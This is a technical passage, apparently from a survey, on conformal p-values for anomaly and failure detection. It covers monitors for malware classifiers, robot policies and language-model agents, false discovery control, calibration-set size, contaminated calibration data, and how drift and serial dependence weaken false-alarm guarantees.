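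Herzog and colleagues compared ten malware classifiers and four versions of Transcendent over 30 months ending in December 2024. The F1 of every method declined, even though each was retrained on up to 400 newly labelled apps a month. One method, CADE, scores apps by their distance from the centre of each class, on the assumption that errors lie far out, but the errors were concentrated near the centres, where confidence was high, as with the redesigned bottles. Transcendent was better at rejecting predictions than at choosing apps to label. All four versions improved the F1 of the predictions they kept, whereas rejecting the least certain predictions lowered it for most of the other classifiers.

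### Robots

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and the robot's current state into movements. A monitor can score the policy at every step, but each step adds another chance of a false alarm. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) handles this by taking the highest score from each successful calibration run and ranking the new run's highest score among them. If the new run is successful and exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability of any alarm during the run is at most the threshold.

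Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores on robot policies that had learned tasks such as folding a towel from human demonstrations. They used only successful runs for training and calibration, and for most scores they varied the threshold over the course of the task. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50 percent. The best score in each setting averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an operator would have to choose a score before seeing the results.

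The most consistent score used a density model and took about 0.04 seconds per step in simulation. Another score sampled 256 possible plans at each step and checked whether they agreed with the previous ones. It took 1.45 seconds, and its alarms usually came after an average successful run would have finished.

Xu and colleagues' scores mostly measure how unusual a run is, not whether it will fail. When they crumpled the towel at the start or changed its colour, some scores with thresholds set on ordinary runs flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new setting helped, but someone has to collect those runs before the monitor is useful there.

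*SAFE* (2025) instead trains its score on successful and failed runs, using the policy's internal features. The score can learn signs of failure this way, but someone has to label the runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found that this score became less reliable when deployment differed from calibration. They added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. The table shows F1 for detecting failures on real robots, averaged over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

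| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Flag every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The added runs helped with both policies. With π0, however, predicting that every run would fail would have given a higher F1 than either method. Averaging over a wide range of thresholds also makes it hard to tell how well the detectors would do at the threshold an operator would choose.

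### Language-model agents

An AI agent built on a language model may take dozens of steps to fix a program or handle a customer's request, and the operator often learns only at the end whether it succeeded. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network to estimate the risk of failure after each step, using records of past runs labeled only as successes or failures. It set the alarm threshold with split conformal calibration on successful runs, for a target false alarm rate of 10 percent. Across four benchmarks of web browsing, customer service, command-line work and other agent tasks, the average share of failed runs that caused an alarm ranged from 56.1 to 93.0 percent.

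Huang and colleagues calibrated several other scores in the same way. Two likelihood-based detectors from earlier work on computer logs caught between 8 and 56 percent of failures. PCA reconstruction error and a neural network that followed the sequence of actions caught most failures on three benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended. A monitor can therefore have high power over whole runs and still leave little time to intervene.

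A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also asked to judge the risk without any training examples. On a sample of 200 partial runs, it ranked the dangerous ones no better than PCA did, and it had to be called at every step. The test covered one language model, and others might do better.

Calibrating on successful runs also assumes that success means acceptable behaviour. Huang and colleagues checked one set of customer-service runs against five rules for using tools and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful. If such runs are in the calibration set, the monitor treats their behaviour as normal.

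*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) uses forecast error for a different purpose, to find the steps that contributed to a known failure. A model trained on successful runs predicts the agent's next state, and the method flags steps where the prediction is far off. Its threshold limits false alarms per step, which suits an investigation after the fact but would not suit live monitoring. If each step had a 5 percent false alarm rate and steps were independent, a normal run of 40 steps would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

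### Detectors without a fixed scoring rule

Split calibration cannot be used with detectors that recompute their scores for each batch of data. Hennhöfer and colleagues name five detectors from a popular Python library that lack a fixed scoring rule: COPOD, ECOD, LOCI, SOS and COF.

Suppose a detector scores each payment by its distance to the nearest other payment in the same batch. The bank scores 1,000 calibration payments together, and most have a close neighbour. It then scores ten new payments together. Each has only nine possible neighbours, so the distances are much larger and many of the p-values are tiny, even if all ten payments are normal. The detector can also miss fraud, because a thousand copies of one fraudulent payment in a batch would all have a distance of zero and a p-value of 1.

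The proof of validity fails here because the calibration scores and the new scores come from different functions. The bank can fix this by measuring every payment's distance to the same set of training payments. It could also use full conformal prediction, which scores the new payment together with the old ones.

A detector's scoring rule can change after calibration. If a vendor updates a language model without changing its name, the new confidence scores come from a different model than the calibration scores. The operator can reuse the old calibration prompts but has to run them through the new model and score them again.

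## False alarms when one calibration set screens many observations

In the earlier example of a bank screening payments at a threshold of 0.01, most alarms were false, and the share of false alarms rises as fraud becomes rarer. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and the power is 80 percent. Among 100,000 payments, the monitor catches 80 of the 100 frauds but also flags about 999 normal payments, so only about 7 percent of its alarms are real.

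Lowering the threshold can increase the share of alarms that are real. At 0.001, about 100 normal payments would raise an alarm, and if the power stayed at 80 percent, 44 percent of the alarms would be real. But power usually falls with the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how common fraud is that day, which the bank does not know. The bank can instead set a target false discovery rate and use the day's p-values to choose the threshold.

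### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The standard way to do this is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. For m observations and a target false discovery rate of α, it takes three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with the limit kα/m, for every k from 1 to m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and flag the observations with the k smallest p-values. If there is no such k, flag nothing.

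Suppose the bank tests ten payments with a target of 0.1, and the five smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.009, 0.033, 0.038 and 0.21. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is over its limit, but the fourth is within its limit, so the bank flags the four payments with the smallest p-values.

The limits come from an estimate of the share of alarms that are false. If all ten payments were normal, about 10 × 0.038 = 0.38 of them would have a p-value of 0.038 or less. Four payments do, so the estimated share is 0.38/4, or 9.5 percent. The procedure uses the highest threshold that keeps this estimate within the target. On a day with many frauds, more p-values are small, so the threshold rises. On a day with no fraud, even one alarm makes the share 100 percent, so a target of 10 percent limits the probability of any alarm to 10 percent.

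The estimate is cautious because it treats every payment as normal. If half of them were fraudulent, the false discovery rate would be at most half the target. Storey's correction recovers some of the lost power by estimating the share of normal observations from the number of large p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the correction also keeps the false discovery rate under the target with conformal p-values.

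The bank needs the whole batch of p-values before it can flag anything. Online versions of the procedure decide on each payment as it arrives. But Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these versions are more conservative in practice because they cannot use later p-values.

### How many calibration points the procedure needs

With 99 calibration points, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. If the bank tests 1,000 payments with a target of 0.1, the limit for the k-th smallest p-value is 0.0001 × k, which reaches 0.01 only when k is 100. The procedure therefore flags nothing unless at least 100 payments have the minimum p-value. About ten normal payments will have it by chance, so on a day with 80 obvious frauds the total would usually be below 100 and the procedure would flag none of them.

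When n calibration points are used to screen m observations, k observations with the minimum p-value can raise an alarm only if n + 1 is at least m/(αk). At α = 0.1, a bank needs at least 9,999 calibration points to catch a single fraud among 1,000 payments.

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, derive nearly the same formula. They find that when n is around m/(αk), the procedure does about as well as it would if the exact distribution of normal scores were known. Here k is now the number of anomalies detectable with that knowledge. When a large share of the observations are detectable anomalies, a tiny calibration set is enough, and some of their simulations used only five or ten points. Rare anomalies require a larger set, and a cleverer procedure would not help much. Mary and Roquain prove that if n is much smaller than m, no method that uses only the scores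 can control the false discovery rate and also match that ideal power for every distribution. Their own application, a search for faint galaxies, had 3.3 million tests and about as many calibration values.

Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure with their nonconform package on Shuttle, a public benchmark of space shuttle readings. They used an isolation forest, 1,000 calibration points and a target false discovery rate of 20 percent. The monitor caught 99 percent of the anomalies, and 18 percent of its alarms were false. That was a single run, but Bates and colleagues got similar averages over many random splits of the same data, with a false discovery rate of 19.6 percent and a power of 98.1 percent.

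Shuttle is an easy case, however, because its anomalies score far above the normal readings and made up a tenth of each test set in the experiments of Bates and colleagues. With the same calibration set and target but only one anomaly among 1,000 observations, the procedure would need at least five observations at the minimum p-value to flag any. It would miss the anomaly, however extreme, unless four normal observations also had that p-value.

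### Why the p-values depend on one another

If the bank's calibration set happens to contain few high scores, the p-values for all new payments are too small, which makes the payments look more unusual than they should. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two normal observations have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration points. With 99 points, the correlation is just under 0.01, but its effect can add up over a large batch.

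Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomaly. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but p-values computed from the same calibration set are not. Bates and colleagues calculate that when both the batch and the calibration set are large, and the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test designed for a false alarm rate of 5 percent has a rate of 20.5 percent. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7 percent. They also derive a corrected version of the test.

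The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid even though the p-values are dependent. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have a property called *positive regression dependence on a subset*. Roughly, when the p-value of a normal observation is higher, the other p-values tend to be higher too. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli had already shown that the procedure controls the false discovery rate under this condition.

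Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof of the property. They add a normal new payment A to the calibration set and count how many scores in this enlarged set are at least as high as that of any other new payment B. The count is independent of A's rank in the set, because A is equally likely to have any rank. B's actual p-value is calculated without A, and removing A lowers the count by one if A's score is at least as high as B's. A higher p-value for A means a lower score, and removing a lower score is less likely to reduce the count. So if A's p-value rises, B's stays the same or rises. The proof assumes the observations are independent and no scores tie.

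Positive dependence makes false alarms come in clumps, which is bad for a method that adds up evidence. But clumping does not raise the false discovery rate, which is the average share of alarms that are false. On a day with no real alarms, the share is 100 percent whether there is one false alarm or ten. P-values that weight some calibration points more than others, a common repair for covariate shift, can lose this protection.

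### An unlucky calibration set

The guarantees above are marginal, so they hold on average over calibration sets. A bank that uses one calibration set for a year may want a *calibration-conditional* guarantee, which holds for that particular set with high probability over its random draw.

The realised false alarm rate can differ a good deal from the threshold. With 99 calibration points and a threshold of 0.05, the monitor flags a payment if its score is higher than the fifth-largest calibration score. The realised rate is the probability that a normal payment exceeds that score. If the data are independent and no scores tie, this rate has the same distribution as the fifth-smallest of 99 random numbers between 0 and 1, which is Beta(5, 95). Its mean is 0.05 and its standard deviation is about 0.02. About one calibration set in twenty gives a false alarm rate above 9 percent.

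For n calibration points and a threshold of α, the realised false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 calibration points, the standard deviation at a threshold of 0.05 falls to 0.007. Lower thresholds need larger calibration sets to keep the same relative spread, because the standard deviation divided by the mean is roughly 1/√(nα). Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 points and a threshold of 0.01, the realised rate could still easily be above 0.015.

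A bank that uses one fixed threshold can lower it to limit the realised false-alarm rate. To be at least 90 percent confident that this rate is no more than 5 percent, the bank can flag only p-values up to 0.02 with 99 calibration points, or up to 0.041 with 999. Lowering the threshold reduces power in both cases, but only slightly with 999 points. The calculation requires the data to be independent, not just exchangeable.

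The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure chooses its threshold from the data, so it needs a correction that works for all thresholds at once. Bates and colleagues replace each p-value with a larger one. With a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, the new p-values are valid at every threshold for the calibration set in use. With 1,000 calibration points, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. To catch a single fraud among 1,000 payments at a target of 0.1, the bank would then need about 46,000 calibration points instead of 9,999. The corrected p-values are independent of one another once the calibration set is fixed, so the bank can also use them in Fisher's test.

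Bates and colleagues compared ordinary and corrected p-values on real data, using an isolation forest, at most 2,000 calibration points and a target false discovery rate of 20 percent. The table shows the false discovery rate that one calibration set in ten exceeded, then the average power.

| Data set | Exceeded by 1 in 10, ordinary | Exceeded by 1 in 10, corrected | Power, ordinary | Power, corrected |
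|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

The correction loses almost no power on Shuttle but more than three quarters of it on Digits. The loss seems smallest where the detector is already good. On the harder data sets, an operator has to decide whether protection against an unlucky calibration set is worth missing most of the anomalies that the ordinary p-values would detect.

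The false discovery rate is an average over days, so even with a good calibration set, the share of alarms that are false on a particular day can be much higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on the actual share. The limits hold for all thresholds simultaneously, so an analyst can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

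### Groups with different false alarm rates

A false alarm rate can be correct overall but wrong for particular groups of customers. Suppose a tenth of the bank's payments come from business accounts, whose payments vary more. With a threshold of 0.01, the monitor might flag 0.5 percent of normal private payments and 5.5 percent of normal business payments. The overall rate is still 1 percent, but a normal business payment is eleven times as likely to be stopped as a normal private one, and business customers receive more than half of the false alarms.

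*Group-wise calibration* fixes this by ranking each business payment only against the business payments in the calibration set. The p-value formula is otherwise unchanged. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate within each group is then at most the threshold. This holds because exchangeable observations remain exchangeable within each group.

The drawback is that each group has less calibration data. If 100 of the bank's 1,000 calibration payments come from businesses, the monitor can flag a business payment at a threshold of 0.01 only if its score is higher than all 100. The realised false alarm rate for businesses then has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) also notes that finer grouping leaves some groups with too few samples, which makes their thresholds unstable.

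The groups shrink quickly when there are several attributes to protect. Five yes-or-no attributes define 32 combinations, so 1,000 calibration points leave an average of 31 for each. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) considers an alternative that keeps the groups larger by computing a separate p-value for each attribute and using the largest. This keeps the false alarm rate under the threshold for every group that a single attribute defines, though not for every combination. The paper's own method uses the data to choose which attributes to protect.

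Ideally, the false alarm rate would be right for every possible input, not only for broad groups. If inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a prediction interval with 90 percent coverage at every input, for every possible distribution, must be infinitely long at least 90 percent of the time. The proof works because the calibration data almost certainly do not contain the exact input being tested. Demand could behave completely differently at exactly 17.3184 degrees without changing the grid operator's records, and the method has to allow for that possibility at every temperature.

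If a monitor's false alarm rate must be at most 10 percent at every input, its probability of flagging any particular combination of weather and demand is at most 10 percent, however strange the combination is. Such a monitor would do no better than raising alarms at random.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues looked for weaker guarantees that would still be useful. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) summarizes this research and describes even these weaker guarantees as inherently difficult to achieve. Group-wise calibration avoids the impossibility result because the calibration set contains many observations from each group.

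*Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) tests for outcomes that are unusual given their inputs, such as a level of demand that is normal in January but not in July. It adapts each p-value to the neighbourhood of the new input. Because these p-values use weights, the proof of positive dependence no longer applies, and the method needs an extra step that removes some flagged observations to control the false discovery rate.

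### Anomalies in the calibration set

Calibration sets usually come from old records, which may contain unnoticed fraud. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually causes fewer false alarms. Unnoticed anomalies tend to have high scores, so they raise the p-values of new observations, and the monitor flags too few of them.

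Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration payments are fraudulent and have the 30 highest scores. At a threshold of 0.05, the monitor flags a payment if its score is higher than the 50th largest. Only 20 of the 970 normal payments are in the top 50, so the false alarm rate is about 2 percent instead of 5 percent. At a threshold of 0.02, the cutoff is the 20th largest score, which belongs to a fraud, so the monitor catches a new fraud only if it scores higher than at least 11 of the 30 old ones.

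Contamination can also increase false alarms if the hidden anomalies have unusually low scores. For example, if a broken meter caused 100 of the grid operator's 1,000 calibration errors to be recorded as zero, normal errors would rank higher among the calibration errors than they should. At a threshold of 0.05, the false alarm rate would rise to about 5.6 percent.

Deleting the highest calibration scores on the assumption that they are anomalies also removes some scores that belong to normal observations, which makes the p-values of new normal observations too small. Bashari and colleagues propose a method called Label-Trim, which has an expert check the observations with the highest scores, typically 50, and removes only those the expert confirms as anomalies.

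They tested it on six image data sets, with a target false alarm rate of 1 percent and a calibration set in which 3 percent of the images were anomalies. The table shows averages over the six.

| Calibration set | False alarm rate | Power relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Highest 3% of scores deleted | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| 50 random images checked, only the normal ones kept | 0% | 0 |
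| Label-Trim, 50 images checked | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| All anomalies removed (ideal) | 1.0% | 1.55 |

Deleting the highest scores from the calibration set gives the most power, but only because it lets the false alarm rate exceed its limit. Checking 50 random images leaves a clean calibration set too small to raise any alarm at a threshold of 0.01. It is far more useful for the expert to check the 50 images with the highest scores.

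Label-Trim has an approximate guarantee if the number of checks is at most α(n + 1), so 50 checks at a threshold of 0.01 require at least 4,999 calibration points. In experiments on Shuttle, the false alarm rate stayed under its target even when Bashari and colleagues exceeded this limit. With heavier contamination, 50 checks do not find all the anomalies, and the monitor remains too cautious. When 5 percent of the images were anomalies, Label-Trim had 1.79 times the power of the uncleaned set, while a perfectly clean set had 1.96 times.

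## How drift breaks the guarantee

Even a calibration set with no anomalies can make a monitor unreliable if conditions have changed since it was collected. The proof that small p-values are rare has two steps. First, in any pool of n + 1 scores, at most a share t can have p-values of t or less, which remains true under drift. Second, if the scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. When drift makes errors larger than they were at calibration, the new score tends to rank near the top, and small p-values become more common than they should be.

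Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the failure by supposing that we know all the scores but not which one is new, and asking how likely each is to be the new one. Suppose the grid operator's forecast errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts during calibration and 150 today. One calibration error and today's error are 50 and 250 megawatts, but we don't know which is which. Without drift, each would be equally likely to be today's, but with this drift the 250-megawatt error is 5.3 times as likely to be today's as the 50-megawatt error.

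With a large calibration set and a threshold of 0.05, the operator flags errors above 196 megawatts. When the standard deviation of the errors rises from 100 to 150 megawatts, the false alarm rate rises from 5 to 19 percent. The relative increase is larger at stricter thresholds. At 0.001, the false alarm rate would rise to 2.8 percent, 28 times what the operator intended.

If the standard deviation instead falls to 70 megawatts, only 0.5 percent of normal days raise an alarm, but the monitor also misses anomalies that it could catch. If a fault adds 200 megawatts to the error, the old cutoff of 196 megawatts catches it 52 percent of the time. A cutoff of 137 megawatts, which fits the smaller errors, would catch it 82 percent of the time.

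The false alarm rate can also change when the errors for each kind of input stay the same. Suppose the monitor flags 2 percent of normal calm days and 32 percent of normal stormy days. If a tenth of the days are stormy, the overall rate is 5 percent. In a year when three tenths are stormy, it is 11 percent.

### A bound on the extra false alarms

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much drift can weaken the guarantee. The limit uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the example, errors above 121 megawatts have a probability of 23 percent before the change and 42 percent after it. No other event's probability changes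 by more, so the distance is 0.19.

The bound applies this distance to whole sequences of scores. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the sequence as it stands and the same sequence after the new score has traded places with the i-th calibration score. Then

false alarm rate ≤ α + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1).

The proof adds one step to the earlier ranking argument. Swapping the new score with the i-th calibration score changes the probability of any event by at most dᵢ. So when both are ranked in the same pool, the new score's probability of having a p-value of at most α exceeds the i-th calibration score's by at most dᵢ. By the counting fact above, the average of these probabilities over the whole pool is at most α, so the new score's probability is at most α plus the average of the distances. If the scores are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

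In the general version, each calibration score has a weight fixed in advance, and the bound on the excess is a weighted sum of the distances. An operator can tighten the bound by giving less weight to scores from different conditions. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) applies the result to anomaly detection and also gives a lower limit on the false alarm rate. If no scores tie, the rate can fall below α by at most the same weighted sum plus a small rounding term.

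In the example with independent errors, each dᵢ is 0.25, so the bound on the false alarm rate is 30 percent, compared with an actual rate of 19 percent. Barber and colleagues also give a simpler formula for independent data, which replaces dᵢ with 2d − d², where d is the distance between an old observation and a new one. This formula gives a bound of 40 percent.

When the standard deviation falls to 70 megawatts, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 27 percent, although the actual rate is 0.5 percent. Total variation measures the size of a change but not its direction, so changes of the same size give the same bound whether they cause false alarms or prevent them. The bound is also loose because it has to hold for every change of a given size, including changes concentrated just above the cutoff. At a threshold of 0.001, the bound after the standard deviation rises to 150 megawatts is 25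 percent, about nine times the actual rate.

The bound is more informative when most of the calibration data are current. If the standard deviation rose 900 days ago and the calibration set holds the last 999 days, only 99 scores are out of date. The bound is then 7.5 percent, and the actual rate is about 5.5 percent.

Small p-values require a large calibration set, but under gradual drift a longer calibration record weakens the guarantee. Suppose the days are independent and the distance between two days' errors grows by at most 0.0001 for each day between them. The excess is then at most about 0.0001 × n, where n is the number of calibration days. This bound is about 1 percentage point for 99 days and 10 points for 999.

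The operator cannot compute the bound from the data, because the distances in it compare probability distributions and the operator has seen only one sequence, with one new score at its end. Later observations would help to estimate the new distribution, but only if the new conditions last, and only after the monitor has had to classify the first of them. Barber and colleagues recommend relying on the bound when there is some prior knowledge of how the data drift, even if only qualitative. They leave open whether a method could determine from the data that coverage will hold.

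The distances at least concern the scores, not the raw data. If the lender's applicants switch email providers and the model ignores email addresses, the inputs change but the distribution of prediction errors may not.

### Changing conditions and serial dependence

An abrupt change, such as the opening of a factory, can make the whole calibration set out of date at once. A gradual change moves the false alarm rate away from its target little by little, so the failure has no clear start date. Barber and colleagues simulated both kinds of change, using full conformal prediction with all past data weighted equally and a target coverage of 90 percent. Coverage averaged 83.5 percent with two abrupt changes and dropped steeply after each one. With steady drift, it averaged 83.8 percent and declined over time.

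They also predicted how much electricity moved between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Coverage was 85.2 percent, so an operator who flagged every value outside its interval would have flagged 14.8 percent instead of the intended 10. When they shuffled the same data to make it exchangeable, coverage was 89.9 percent, so the shortfall came from the order of the data and not from a poor model. Most of the shortfall occurred in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier, and coverage later recovered.

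Seasonal change differs from lasting drift because old conditions return. Suppose the standard deviation of the operator's errors is 150 megawatts in the winter half of the year and 70 in the summer half. With a threshold of 0.05, a monitor calibrated on whole years flags about 5 percent of normal days over a year, as intended, but about 10 percent in winter and almost none in summer. Calibrating each season separately, as with groups of customers, fixes this if next winter resembles the last.

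Serial dependence can break exchangeability even in a *stationary* process, in which a stretch of any given length has the same joint distribution whenever it starts. For example, if today's noon temperature in the hourly data described earlier traded places with one from last month, both would probably look wrong beside their neighbours. That would make the distance large, so the bound based on trading places can be large even without drift.

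*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) proves that ordinary split calibration still has nearly the right coverage for many stationary processes. The main condition is β-mixing, which means that observations far apart in time are approximately independent. Many common models satisfy it, including Markov chains and the standard models of financial volatility.

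Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove a sharper result. If the model was trained on separate data and scores each observation by itself, the loss of coverage is at most

τ / (n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for any gap τ, where β(τ) measures the dependence that remains between stretches of data separated by τ observations. In outline, they cut the sequence in two, delete τ scores at the cut and exchange the two pieces. If the pieces are nearly independent, the exchange hardly alters the joint distribution. The deleted scores can move the new score's rank by at most τ places, which accounts for the first term.

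Suppose stretches of the operator's hourly errors are independent once they are more than 24 hours apart. With 999 calibration hours and a threshold of 0.05, Barber and Pananjady's bound limits the false alarm rate to at most 7.4 percent, a loss of 2.4 percentage points. An earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues has a loss of order √(τ/n), where τ is the 24-hour gap and n is the number of calibration hours. That would be about 15 percentage points here, before constants and logarithmic factors. Barber and Pananjady also construct stationary processes whose loss is within a constant factor of their bound, so under these assumptions the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Similar results hold for models that use recent observations or were trained on the data just before the calibration period, with extra terms for the added dependence.

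These results describe averages over all the histories the process could have produced. In any one stretch, dependent errors make false alarms cluster. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, consider an operator whose 90 percent intervals contain the true demand only 85 percent of the time over the next evaluation period, and ask whether the shortfall is due to a fault or to chance.

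With 1,000 calibration hours, 300 test hours and independent errors, the standard error of the coverage is 2 percentage points, so a shortfall of 5 points is strong evidence of a problem. If misses in neighbouring hours instead have a correlation of 0.6, which fades geometrically with distance, the standard error doubles to 4 points and the same shortfall could plausibly be due to chance. Zhai and colleagues estimate the standard error by dividing the calibration period into blocks and measuring how much coverage varies between them. Operators can use this estimate to test whether coverage has really dropped, but the test is approximate and needs long records.

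In *long-memory* processes, correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. Zhai and colleagues show that, for a class of these processes, fluctuations in coverage shrink more slowly than usual as the amount of data grows, and may not follow a normal distribution. In one case, halving the fluctuations takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. A monitor could then raise far too many false alarms for months even though the process never changed.

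### An anomaly or a change in conditions

A conformal p-value tests the joint claim that the new observation is normal and that conditions are the same as during calibration. A small p-value is evidence that at least one part of this claim is false, but it cannot show which.

Suppose the operator monitors 1,000 days at a threshold of 0.05. On 890 days nothing is wrong. On 100 days the standard deviation of the errors is 150 megawatts instead of 100, and on 10 days a faulty meter adds 200 megawatts to the error. The monitor should raise about 45 alarms on the ordinary days, 19 on the noisier days and 5 on the days with a faulty meter. An alarm with a p-value of 0.03 could have come from any of the three groups of days.

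Martinez Gil and colleagues, who monitor industrial signals, note that a large forecast error may indicate either an anomaly or a shift to another operating mode. If a pump speeds up because production has increased, its vibration can be unusual compared with the calibration set even though the pump is healthy. Their p-values measure how extreme a score is relative to past, ideally normal, conditions. The researchers leave it to an expert to decide what the departure means.

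An operator who mistakes drift for a run of anomalies will keep sending reviewers false alarms. If the operator instead mistakes a failing sensor for drift, they may recalibrate on its readings, and the monitor will then treat the failure as normal. The number and timing of the alarms can help distinguish drift from a fault, since a lasting change affects many observations, but a fault can last too. The operator therefore also needs information that the p-value does not contain, such as a maintenance log or readings from a second sensor.

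### Supply-chain models during COVID-19

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) measured how differently one event can affect different models. Lee used a public set of supply-chain records with eight classification tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms. Lee trained boosted decision trees on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the data from February to July 2020, and tested them on the other half and on later data. The target coverage was 90 percent, and the table shows averages over 50 repetitions.

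| Task | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms (order) | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the true payment terms fell outside the prediction set would have flagged 86 percent of the later records, while the same monitor for sales offices would have flagged almost none.

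Three standard shift indicators were not useful for predicting this difference. One measures a distance between old and new data, another trains a classifier to tell them apart, and the third, common in credit scoring, compares the frequencies of values. All three detected a shift in every task, but none had a rank correlation above 0.19 with the loss of coverage.

A likely reason is that a change in an input harms a model only if the model relies on that input. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied mainly on document numbers, which hardly overlapped between the training and test data. The sales-office model relied on the sales organisation, which was much more stable.

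New document numbers appear every year, so the pandemic may not fully explain the loss of coverage. Lee repeated the test on data from 2018 and 2019 and found losses 6 to 143 times smaller. This suggests that the pandemic contributed, although the training periods also differed.

Lee proposes a warning sign that needs no test data, which is the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important input. Its rank correlation with coverage loss was 0.83 across the eight original tasks and 0.85 when eight tasks from other fields were added. It was the only one of five similar measures to reach statistical significance on the original tasks. But the correlation was only 0.43 for neural networks and 0.30 for random forests, which average many independent trees. The sales-office model exceeded the proposed danger level of 40 percent but lost almost no coverage. The measure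 may help people choose which boosted-tree models to watch most closely, but a low value is only weak evidence that a model will keep its coverage.

Repairs also had uneven results. Quarterly retraining raised coverage for shipping condition by 18.9 percentage points, but it raised coverage for sales group only from 0 to 2.2 percent. An online correction recovered much of the lost coverage in the three worst tasks, but its prediction sets for sales group contained 74 to 89 percent of the 459 possible answers, which made them nearly useless.

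### Vision-language models on unfamiliar images

Average coverage can also hide the failure. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026), Sharma and Dutta tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three vision-language models that match images with text and can classify an image into categories the user names in words. They calibrated the models for a target coverage of 90 percent on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and then tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings of each class.

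Overall coverage on the drawings fell modestly, to about 86 percent for all three models, but in the worst class no prediction set included the right answer. Between 10 and 12 percent of the classes had coverage below 70 percent. With 50 images per class, a class whose true coverage is 90 percent would almost never score that low by chance.

Average coverage held up because the models still classified many drawings correctly. The prediction set contained the true class at least 97 percent of the time when a model's first choice was right, but only 65 to 75 percent of the time when it was wrong. Classes with many wrong first choices therefore had low coverage. Measurements on the photographs did not identify these classes well, since a class's accuracy, coverage and average confidence on photographs had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19 with its coverage on drawings.

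Calibrating each class separately on photographs raised the worst coverage on new photographs from about 20 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, but it barely changed the share of classes that failed on drawings. Group-wise calibration requires new members of a group to be exchangeable with the old ones, and a drawing of a dog is not exchangeable with photographs of dogs.

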